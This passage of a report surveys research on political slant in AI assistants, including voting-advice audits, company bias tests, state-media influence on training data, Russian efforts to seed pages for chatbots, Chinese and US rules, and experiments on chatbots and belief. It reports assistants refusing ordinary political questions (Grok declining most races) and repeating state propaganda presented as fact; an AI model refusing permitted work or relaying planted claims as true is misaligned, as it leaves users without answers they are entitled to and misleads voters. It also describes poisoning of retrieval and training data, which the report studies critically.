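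Grok's tilt may have come largely from its searches, which returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates by name, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. But Convovo changed the question and the search setting together, so it's unclear which change caused the refusals.

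In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) studied the influence of sources in more detail. During the campaign for Japan's lower house election in February 2026, they sent five models 36,300 requests from invented voters. Each request gave the voter's gender, region and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, and asked the model to search the web and choose one of eleven parties. Most also gave the voter's most important issue and their opinion on it.

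When given no political opinion, the models showed no common left-wing bias. Three of them recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party in 41–50% of cases, and the other two refused more than half the time. A left-leaning opinion made all five much more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though two smaller parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on the constitution and the models could also have recommended a larger centre-left party. Opposing a change to the constitution, for example, raised the chance of a Communist recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern after the election.

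The Communist Party is a reasonable recommendation for someone who shares its view of the constitution, but several parties fit, and the models were slanted in how they chose among them.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the choice to what the models retrieve. The Communist Party keeps its whole website open to AI systems, including its newspaper *Akahata*, which looks like a commercial news site. Many major Japanese newspapers try to block AI crawlers. A model searching for material on a left-wing position therefore finds a lot of the party's own writing and may mistake it for independent reporting. The evidence for this confusion is mixed. In a separate test, the models reliably classified newspapers and broadcasters as news media, but the rate at which they classified a party's own news page that way varied widely by page and by model. If the retrieval explanation is right, newspapers that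 block crawlers to protect their copyright leave partisan sites with more influence over the answers.

The mechanism is plausible, but one of the paper's results suggests it is not the full explanation. The two versions of Grok drew mostly on national newspapers, yet their recommendations shifted most towards the Communists. If a shortage of journalism were the main cause, Grok's recommendations should have shifted least. The models may also have learned from their training text to associate opposition to constitutional change with the Communists, who have campaigned against such change for decades.

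In February and March 2026, researchers created fictional voters from real candidates' answers to a Danish newspaper's election quiz, then asked chatbots without live search which party each voter should choose. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* reports that the chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never recommended three other parties, including the long-established Venstre and Conservatives, as a first choice. When the chatbots took the quiz themselves, their answers placed them at the centre or to its left. Their recommendations did not simply favour the left, so a test that measures only left-right lean would miss most of the harm to Venstre.

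### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One version of OpenAI's GPT-5 model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. Answers to most questions showed little bias, but answers to charged ones showed a moderate amount.

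Charged liberal questions pulled answers off balance more than charged conservative ones. Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative askers moved the models much further than liberal askers did. Both results may hold if models start slightly left of centre, because a liberal question then moves the answer further from balance, while a conservative question first has to move it back across the centre.

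OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased. The test leaves out web search and covers mainly American English, so it couldn't detect the pattern that Miyazaki and Hall found in Japan.

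Anthropic tests whether Claude treats opposite requests alike, using 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then to argue the opposite. A model that defended one position at length and the other in a single sentence would score poorly. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic reported 95% and 96% for two newer Claude models in April 2026.

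A model can do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's, since arguing either side on request is a different skill from presenting both sides unprompted. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, although respondents in the Westwood study had rated Grok, possibly a different version, the most slanted model. Anthropic acknowledges that it tested only single questions about American politics. It also concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

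Hall objects to companies using their own models as judges, partly because a model may share the bias it is meant to detect and partly because the public won't trust the result. The Westwood study found that models' ratings of slant often differ from people's. Anthropic did check its grader against a competitor's, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only noted that the issue was complex and didn't do what was asked. Claude failed such pairs. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4, so the choice of judge can change how a rival's product scores. Brookings criticises both companies for a lack of transparency. The criticism is fairer to OpenAI than to Anthropic, which has published its questions and method.

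### Neutrality when one side is wrong more often

All these tests depend on some idea of a neutral answer. The Post looked for answers that gave both sides, the Westwood study for answers that readers found unslanted, and Anthropic for equal effort. The party comparisons mostly treat a position near the middle as neutral. President Trump's order on federal purchases of AI requires neutrality but doesn't specify how to measure it.

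Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because bias is a departure from neutrality, and neutrality has no clear definition. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor whom the Post interviewed, considers neutrality only one value among several and worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Many scholars argue that a middle position is also a position and tends to help whichever side is already stronger.

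Accuracy can also look like slant. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus. Suppose two parties in a debate each make ten checkable claims, and eight of the first party's claims are true but only five of the second's. An assistant that never errs will confirm more claims for the first party, and someone who measures slant by counting confirmations will call it biased.

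Comparing an assistant's mistakes on each party's claims gives a better measure of slant. On factual questions, an assistant is neutral if its chance of judging a claim correctly doesn't depend on which party made it. It would fail if it accepted one side's false claims and doubted the other's true ones, however many claims it confirmed in total. Applying this definition still requires someone to establish what is true, and official experts are sometimes wrong, as the WHO was when it denied early in the pandemic that COVID-19 was airborne.

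Companies train assistants to be harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that this training must produce a left lean, because its aims coincide with left-wing principles such as inclusivity and avoiding harm. On this view, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against safe AI.

The argument from honesty has some force on subjects such as climate change, where one party's politicians more often reject the evidence. The argument from preventing harm assumes a left-wing account of harm. Opponents of abortion also want to prevent harm, but they disagree with its supporters about who suffers it. The measurements also don't support the claim that a left-wing lean is inevitable, because Barmettler's models voted like centrists and the models Aldahoul and colleagues tested took strongly conservative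 positions on some issues. Ordinary causes could explain much of the lean. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* suggests that the news and academic writing in the training text skews liberal, and companies can adjust the result. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic, and the next day's version named low fertility instead.

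No fact settles whether a state should execute murderers, so accuracy can't justify a one-sided answer about the death penalty. Hall thinks an assistant should set out the main perspectives on such questions and state a conclusion where the evidence is overwhelming. Deciding which kind of question it faces is difficult. In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done society more harm, and it answered that each individual should decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but two years later Gemini still offered a case for military conquest.

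### Newspapers and officials

Slanted sources of political information existed long before AI assistants. Hall cites research by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin finding that almost 90% of the urban American dailies covering politics in 1870 advertised a link to a party. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required US broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Many critics believe the rule mainly led stations to avoid those issues, much as some assistants now refuse political questions.

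People who dislike an assistant's political slant may gain less by switching than readers of a partisan newspaper would, since most models lean the same way. On Smartvote, leading models from different companies agreed with one another more (92.3%) than politicians in the same Swiss party did (88.6%). The forced choices of Grok and GPT show that this similarity among models could change.

The slant of official statements can change with an election. In 2025, after a change of president, the CDC adopted new wording on vaccines and autism, and an assistant that faithfully relayed the agency's page would have changed its answer too. Whether assistants are more or less slanted than the press or the government has not been measured, because none of these studies had the same people rate chatbot answers, newspaper articles and press releases.

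## How governments and propaganda networks shape what assistants say

Governments can also introduce political slant into an assistant's answers by publishing text that AI companies later use for training or that assistants retrieve, or by regulating the companies. Readers of the *People's Daily* usually know that it belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, but an assistant asked about China may repeat the same claims in its own words without naming the newspaper, and the user may take them for a neutral summary.

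### Training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the first route in six studies. Five concern China and "state-coordinated media", meaning news that the state scripts or selects. The researchers used 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

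They first looked for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls. Of its nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents, 3.1 million (1.64%) shared long runs of wording with the state-coordinated articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a company that excluded those sites from its training data would still keep most of this text.

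OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and gave each model the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had therefore almost certainly seen this wording in training, but the test doesn't show that it affects their answers.

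The third study tested that directly. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted its answers in the same direction, but less. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text answered that it was, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

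This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text, so it provides most of the causal evidence. It shows that scripted articles can shift a model's answers, but not how far they have shifted ChatGPT's, because the test model was small and was trained on the articles last, when training has the strongest effect.

The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers from GPT-3.5, with one answer translated so that they couldn't tell which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When an AI model judged a wider set of products, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2%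 for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Because the researchers chose the language of each question, these two studies show that language changes the answer, but they don't show why. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, even without government influence.

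The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers, so that the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country's government more favourably in the national language than in English. Where the press was free, there was little difference, or the national language produced slightly less favourable answers. If the difference arose only because people everywhere write kindly about their own country, it should have appeared in the free countries too. The result is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from free ones in many other ways, such as how much text their people put online. But the pattern appeared only for questions about the country itself, not for questions about the United States or China in the same languages.

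Most of the audits of commercial models ran between November 2023 and February 2025, on products that companies have since replaced. One of the researchers, the political scientist Solomon Messing, reran the main tests on current models. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship, though a correlation this strong is possible even if the tilt is small. Every current model gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models had memorised far more of the state phrases than the older ones. Larger models memorise more of their training data, so advances in capability may be making this problem worse.

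Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional. State media have an advantage as training text because they repeat the same phrases and are free to read, while many commercial newspapers charge readers or block AI companies. Harmless institutions can have the same advantage. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, the researchers found signs that public health communication also influences models, and that this influence depends on whether a language is spoken mainly in one country. A health ministry that publishes its vaccine calendar clearly and often may be improving the answers parents get from assistants.

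### Data voids and the Pravda network

Retrieval gives propagandists a faster way to influence assistants, because a page can affect answers as soon as an assistant's search finds it. The easiest targets are data voids, topics with so little reliable text that anyone who publishes on them can shape the answers. Researchers first used the term for search engines.

In July 2026, Russian state media reported that Russian troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, this hadn't happened, and mainstream outlets don't report that a village hasn't been captured. GDI asked Mistral Large, a French model, eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye. Its answers ranged from yes, citing the Russian defence ministry with no caveat, to a statement that there was no evidence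 for the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 also repeated the ministry's announcement, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media and that it couldn't find independent confirmation.

The best-known attempt to exploit this weakness is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper in the Yale experiment. According to EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, the French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024. The network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media accounts on many sites that look independent. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024.

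In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for AI systems to absorb. The finding was widely covered but soon met with doubts. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, raised the possibility that concern about grooming was a moral panic.

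*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test meant to distinguish between the two explanations in its title. In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from accounts in Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times per city. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned famous falsehoods that many outlets had debunked, and five matched obscure claims found in Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The links came almost entirely in response to the obscure questions, where the chatbot's search had little else to find. If grooming had worked broadly, they should have appeared for all kinds of questions. The paper also faults NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim in order to flag it.

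Neither the 5% nor the 33% is the rate an ordinary user would see, because both teams chose questions they expected to cause trouble. But data voids still seem a better explanation than grooming, at least for retrieval, and later tests have also found few links to the network. Counting links can't show whether Pravda text has influenced models through training, because a model gives no link for what it learned that way. Even 3.6 million articles are a small part of the English-language web, but they might matter more in a language with much less text online.

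Russia still seems to be trying this method. The International Intrigue newsletter *how to poison a chatbot* cites leaked documents, obtained by Bloomberg, in which a Kremlin-linked unit describes creating 200,000 German web pages to influence the sources AI systems use. The documents are evidence of effort, but they may overstate the unit's success, because propagandists have reasons to exaggerate it to whoever pays them.

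### Russian state media in the answers

Assistants cite open state outlets much more often than the covert Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five Western European languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state, and many of these sources are under EU sanctions. Only two links in the answers led to the Pravda network.

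The assistants cited Russian state sources more often when a question was slanted towards Russia: 11% of the time for neutral questions, such as whether Ukraine was having trouble recruiting soldiers, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian premise, and 24% for those that demanded evidence for one. Gemini cited such sources least and sometimes refused the loaded questions. ChatGPT cited them most. In three languages it cited an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on alleged Ukrainian war crimes. It had found the article reposted on an Azerbaijani site, so a filter that blocked only RT's own address would have missed it.

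ISD counted citations, and an answer may cite the Russian foreign ministry accurately for Russia's position. A reader who asks for evidence that NATO is prolonging the war is also likely to get Russian sources, because Russian outlets publish a lot of material making that case. The 11% for neutral questions is therefore the more worrying number, although it rests on about 100 answers to translations of the same five questions.

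ISD found little difference between the five languages it tested, but Russian wasn't one of them. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, included Russian. It collected 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. During the Swedish election, the figure for Russian was 20.9%. The centre's NATO accreditation gives it an interest in the subject, and deciding which outlets a state influences takes judgement, but the study used the same classification for every language.

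These results don't fit the data-void explanation well. The state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, and their share didn't rise as the election approached, as it might have if someone had been running a campaign. The likelier cause is that an assistant answering in Russian searches for pages in Russian, and Russian state media publish many of them. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified the outlets as state-affiliated. A Russian-speaking voter in Riga would have had to recognise the outlets' names to know this.

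GDI tested how often assistants adopt false claims, which is separate from how often they cite state sources. It chose only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets ignored. Claude and Mistral each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, though this includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%. These rates are high, but few people ask about such topics.

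The British think tank Demos studied material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Wagner mercenary group. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, another 31% used its claims without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. A test that scores answers only as true or false can easily overlook answers of the second kind. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller, who co-wrote the study, points out that planting pages for assistants to retrieve uses the same techniques as an existing marketing industry, which companies pay to get their brands into AI answers.

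### Chatbots compared with search engines

Assistants did better in NPR and NewsGuard's test of false stories from Russia, China and Iran, where chatbots failed less often than search engines. In one story, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

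Chatbots have an advantage on such questions because they can search in several languages and weigh sources against each other. When NPR asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only debunking of one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English. A search engine would probably never have shown that page to an English speaker.

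The AI summaries on search pages were less reliable. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for. After NPR shared the failures with Microsoft, those searches no longer produced a summary. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still offered useful context. Some did. Meta AI, for example, wrongly reported that the French magazine *Le Point* had published a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally, but warned in its sixth paragraph, which few readers reach, that it couldn't find official confirmation.

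The choice of stories helps explain why NPR's results differ from GDI's. NPR tested claims that NewsGuard had already investigated, many of them about events that the world's press was covering, while GDI deliberately looked for claims that nobody had covered. NPR also asked its questions only in English, where reporting that contradicts Moscow is plentiful. A Russian speaker in Latvia who asked the same 30 questions in Russian might well have got worse answers.

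The AI answers and the search engines cited state media at similar rates, so assistants didn't create this exposure. But they do change how the material is presented. A search result from RT shows RT's name, while an assistant may blend RT's claim with Reuters' reporting in a single sentence.

### China's rules

Governments can also tell companies directly what their assistants may say. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. The measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also cover discrimination and false information. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must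 undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

Waight and colleagues compared answers from DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's were more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. Among the nine current models that Messing compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first for favourability to China in both Chinese and English, and some of its English answers contained party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The tilt in English suggests that training text isn't the only cause, because state-coordinated text mostly affects answers in Chinese and languages with a similar script. DeepSeek probably also trains its models to give approved answers. Outsiders can't fully separate the effect of that training from the effect of the text, since a Chinese company may also use more Chinese text.

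The Chinese rules make the government the judge of criticism of itself, and they leave users without the means to find out when it is wrong. Under these rules, an assistant in early 2020 could hardly have told people that local officials were playing down a new virus. Beijing's defenders could argue that a state responsible for public order shouldn't let a handful of companies decide what hundreds of millions of people hear about their own country. Elected governments also worry about the power of those companies.

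The rules also affect people abroad, because people in other countries use DeepSeek, and developers can download its models and build them into products with different names. A user who knows that a model comes from China can still discount its answers about Taiwan, but someone who asks ChatGPT about Xi Jinping in Chinese has no such warning.

### The American order on "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI output. It allows federal agencies to buy only AI models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not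 intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order doesn't cover the versions that the public uses. It advises caution about regulating the workings of models sold to private customers, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms. In it, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, told agencies on 11 December 2025 to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. A vendor must at least supply its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that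 break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the model's standing instructions on contested questions and the results of bias tests. OMB suggests, for example, testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics, much like Anthropic's test of even-handedness. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance doesn't bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

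Most of what the White House's guidance on "woke" AI requires is paperwork that large AI companies already produce. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that the guidance uses the word "woke" only when it gives the order's title, and that it reads like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

There is a reasonable case for the order. If a federal agency uses an assistant to answer citizens' questions, the assistant becomes an official source, and officials aren't supposed to favour a party when they explain a benefit or a tax rule. The measurements of left-leaning answers give a government some grounds to ask vendors for evidence. The order's requirement to admit uncertainty would also have improved much of the official advice given in 2020.

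The strongest objection to the order is that agencies run by the president's appointees judge whether a model is neutral. The order names one side's ideas as the threat, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it was mainly aimed at DEI. A company with a large contract has an incentive to avoid answers that might annoy those agencies. Since maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two, changes made for a federal customer could also reach the public. A later administration could use the same terms to push models in the opposite political direction.

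Under OMB's disclosure list, agencies may ask whether a vendor has altered its model to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answers could reveal changes made for China or the EU, but the list includes no disclosure to the public of changes made for the U.S. government.

The order is much weaker than China's rules. It applies only to government purchases, so a company can still sell a partisan assistant to anyone else, and American newspapers can criticise the order. Its influence on answers is unknown because no test has compared the same models before and after the contract terms took effect, whereas DeepSeek's tilt is easy to measure.

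### When a rival becomes a channel

An assistant can repeat a government's words without serving that government. North Carolina law sets the voter registration deadline and the state's election board administers it, so an assistant should give the board's date and not balance it with a blog that disagrees. But a defence ministry has no authority to settle whether its troops have captured a village. On such claims, a government is one source among several and usually has a stake in what people believe.

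An assistant becomes a channel for a government when it treats the second kind of claim like the first. This can happen either because nobody else has published anything, as with Volnoye, because the assistant didn't search in the language of the other accounts, or because a regulator has ruled those accounts out. In all these cases, the most useful thing an answer can include is who made the claim. Claude named the source for Volnoye, while Mistral's worst answers treated the source's word as final.

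Companies could instead block known propaganda sites, as GDI proposes. When GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites, the number of answers with state-aligned sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Yet Claude agreed with the false claim in 13 of the 34 answers with one setting and 10 with the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. Presumably the claims had reached sites that weren't on the list, or the model already knew them. Blocking also makes it harder for an assistant to report accurately what Moscow is claiming. ISD would accept clear labels on state sources as an alternative, which would at least show readers who published a source, as a newspaper's masthead used to.

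Labels don't help with training text, which has no source to display. The burden there falls mostly on people whose own press is controlled, including people in Hong Kong and Turkey, where judging sources ranks especially high among the uses of chatbots for news. Turkey is among the 37 countries in the study by Waight and colleagues. Hong Kong isn't, but when the researchers trained Llama on scripted mainland news, the tilt carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese, the script used in Hong Kong. Someone there who can read English would probably get a more independent answer by asking in English.

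## Experiments on what talking to an assistant does to knowledge and belief

A slanted or mistaken answer matters only if it changes what somebody believes, and surveys and audits cannot show whether it does. Surveys compare people who chose to use assistants with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Audits score answers that perhaps nobody read. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to talk to an assistant or do something else. With enough participants, the groups start out much alike, so if their beliefs differ afterwards, the assignment is the likely cause.

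What a result means depends on what the comparison group did. An assistant may do better than no information and still do worse than a government leaflet. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) adds that random assignment determines who enters a conversation but not what happens in it. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to the "incivil" version of a chatbot experiment, but they would hardly have the same conversation. To learn whether one ingredient of a conversation, such as facts, matters, researchers have to vary that ingredient too.

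### Chatbots compared with search engines

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,147 people in the UK rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

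Researching a topic made people believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. In the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by only 0.02. The plausible range for the second figure is −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could be anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search users took about 20.

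The chatbots in this trial mostly had no web search, and the search engines showed no AI summaries, so both groups used tools that are less common now. The trial also measured beliefs only before and right after participants did their research.

Recognising a true statement is a modest kind of knowledge, and some experiments have tested for deeper knowledge. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues had 194 people list arguments for and against a debated proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after researching it with a search engine or a chatbot. They expected chatbot users to come up with fewer new arguments and to reason less well about their own position, but found no significant difference on either measure. With about 97 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Yu and colleagues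 also cite a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants, in which people who learned from AI summaries ended up with shallower knowledge than people who searched the web themselves.

People may not notice when they have learned less. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which 894 people in the United States and India received the same political information either through a chatbot or as a plain list. The chatbot group felt more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. This is a reason to discount surveys in which people say chatbots make them better informed.

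### Chatbots compared with official health pages

The most direct test of an assistant against an official source concerns the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the UK whose children were eligible for the vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, hadn't had it. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

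One group of parents spent at least three minutes reading their own country's official material, from the CDC, the NHS or the Public Health Agency of Canada. Two other groups spent at least as long with a chatbot running GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for hesitating. For one of these groups the chatbot wrote in its usual style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and for the other it kept to three conversational sentences at a time. A fourth group saw nothing.

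Compared with that last group, the official pages raised parents' intentions to vaccinate the most (*d* = 0.53), followed by the usual chatbot (0.48) and the conversational one (0.33). The difference between the first two is too small to mean much. After 45 days, the official pages still had a modest effect and neither chatbot had any. None of the three led more parents to report vaccinating the child.

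The chatbots' tailoring evidently gave them no advantage over the 600 or so words a health agency had written for everyone. More parents also dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 72 of 648 started the session but never gave a final answer, compared with 9 of 325 who had the official pages. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, but if the parents who quit were the least persuadable, the chatbots' results may still be inflated.

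The trial compares the content of the two sources but not their reach. Sehgal and colleagues paid parents to spend three minutes on an agency's page. Outside the trial, a worried parent may never open that page but will happily ask a chatbot.

### Correcting false beliefs

Interest in using chatbots to correct false beliefs began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in Science in 2024. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot used evidence to argue against their version of it. Their belief fell and was still lower when the researchers checked again later. This surprised people who had thought that evidence couldn't change conspiracy beliefs because those beliefs meet psychological needs.

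Later trials have found the same thing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a running review in which such dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. An effect of that size means that about two-thirds of the comparison group believe the theory more strongly than the average person who had the dialogue.

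It is less clear why the dialogues work. A 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues found that they reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people think they are talking to a human, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people assuming machines are objective. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of the dialogue matter, and its title suggests the researchers' answer is the facts. In the first study, with 1,290 people, they removed one feature of the original dialogue at a time and compared each reduced version with the full one. In the second, with 903 people, they tested whether a single message could replace the dialogue, with a conversation on an unrelated subject as the control.

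*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested prebunking, which means refuting false claims before people encounter them. Between 24 October and 4 November 2024, the researchers gave 5,432 registered US voters AI-written material about election rumours, either as an article or through a chatbot built on GPT-4o. A control group got AI-written material on other voting topics. Everyone then read real articles alleging, for example, that non-citizens could swing the vote in Arizona or that the voter rolls in New Mexico were full of dead people.

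On a scale from 0 to 10, the prebunking lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points immediately, and by 0.20 points when the researchers contacted 4,385 of the voters again in mid-November. It also lowered agreement with rumours on the topic that the material hadn't covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Confidence that the national vote would be accurate rose by 0.16 points before the election, but the effect afterwards was too small to distinguish from zero.

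These effects are small compared with those of the conspiracy dialogues, perhaps because Linegar and colleagues kept their chatbot to a script and ran the trial in the last days of a presidential campaign. The chatbot reduced belief in the rumours no more than the article did. Only 624 people got the article, so the trial could have missed a small difference, but a page of text may achieve most of the reduction that a conversation does. Much of the chatbot's background information came from the federal cybersecurity agency, so it was partly relaying an official source.

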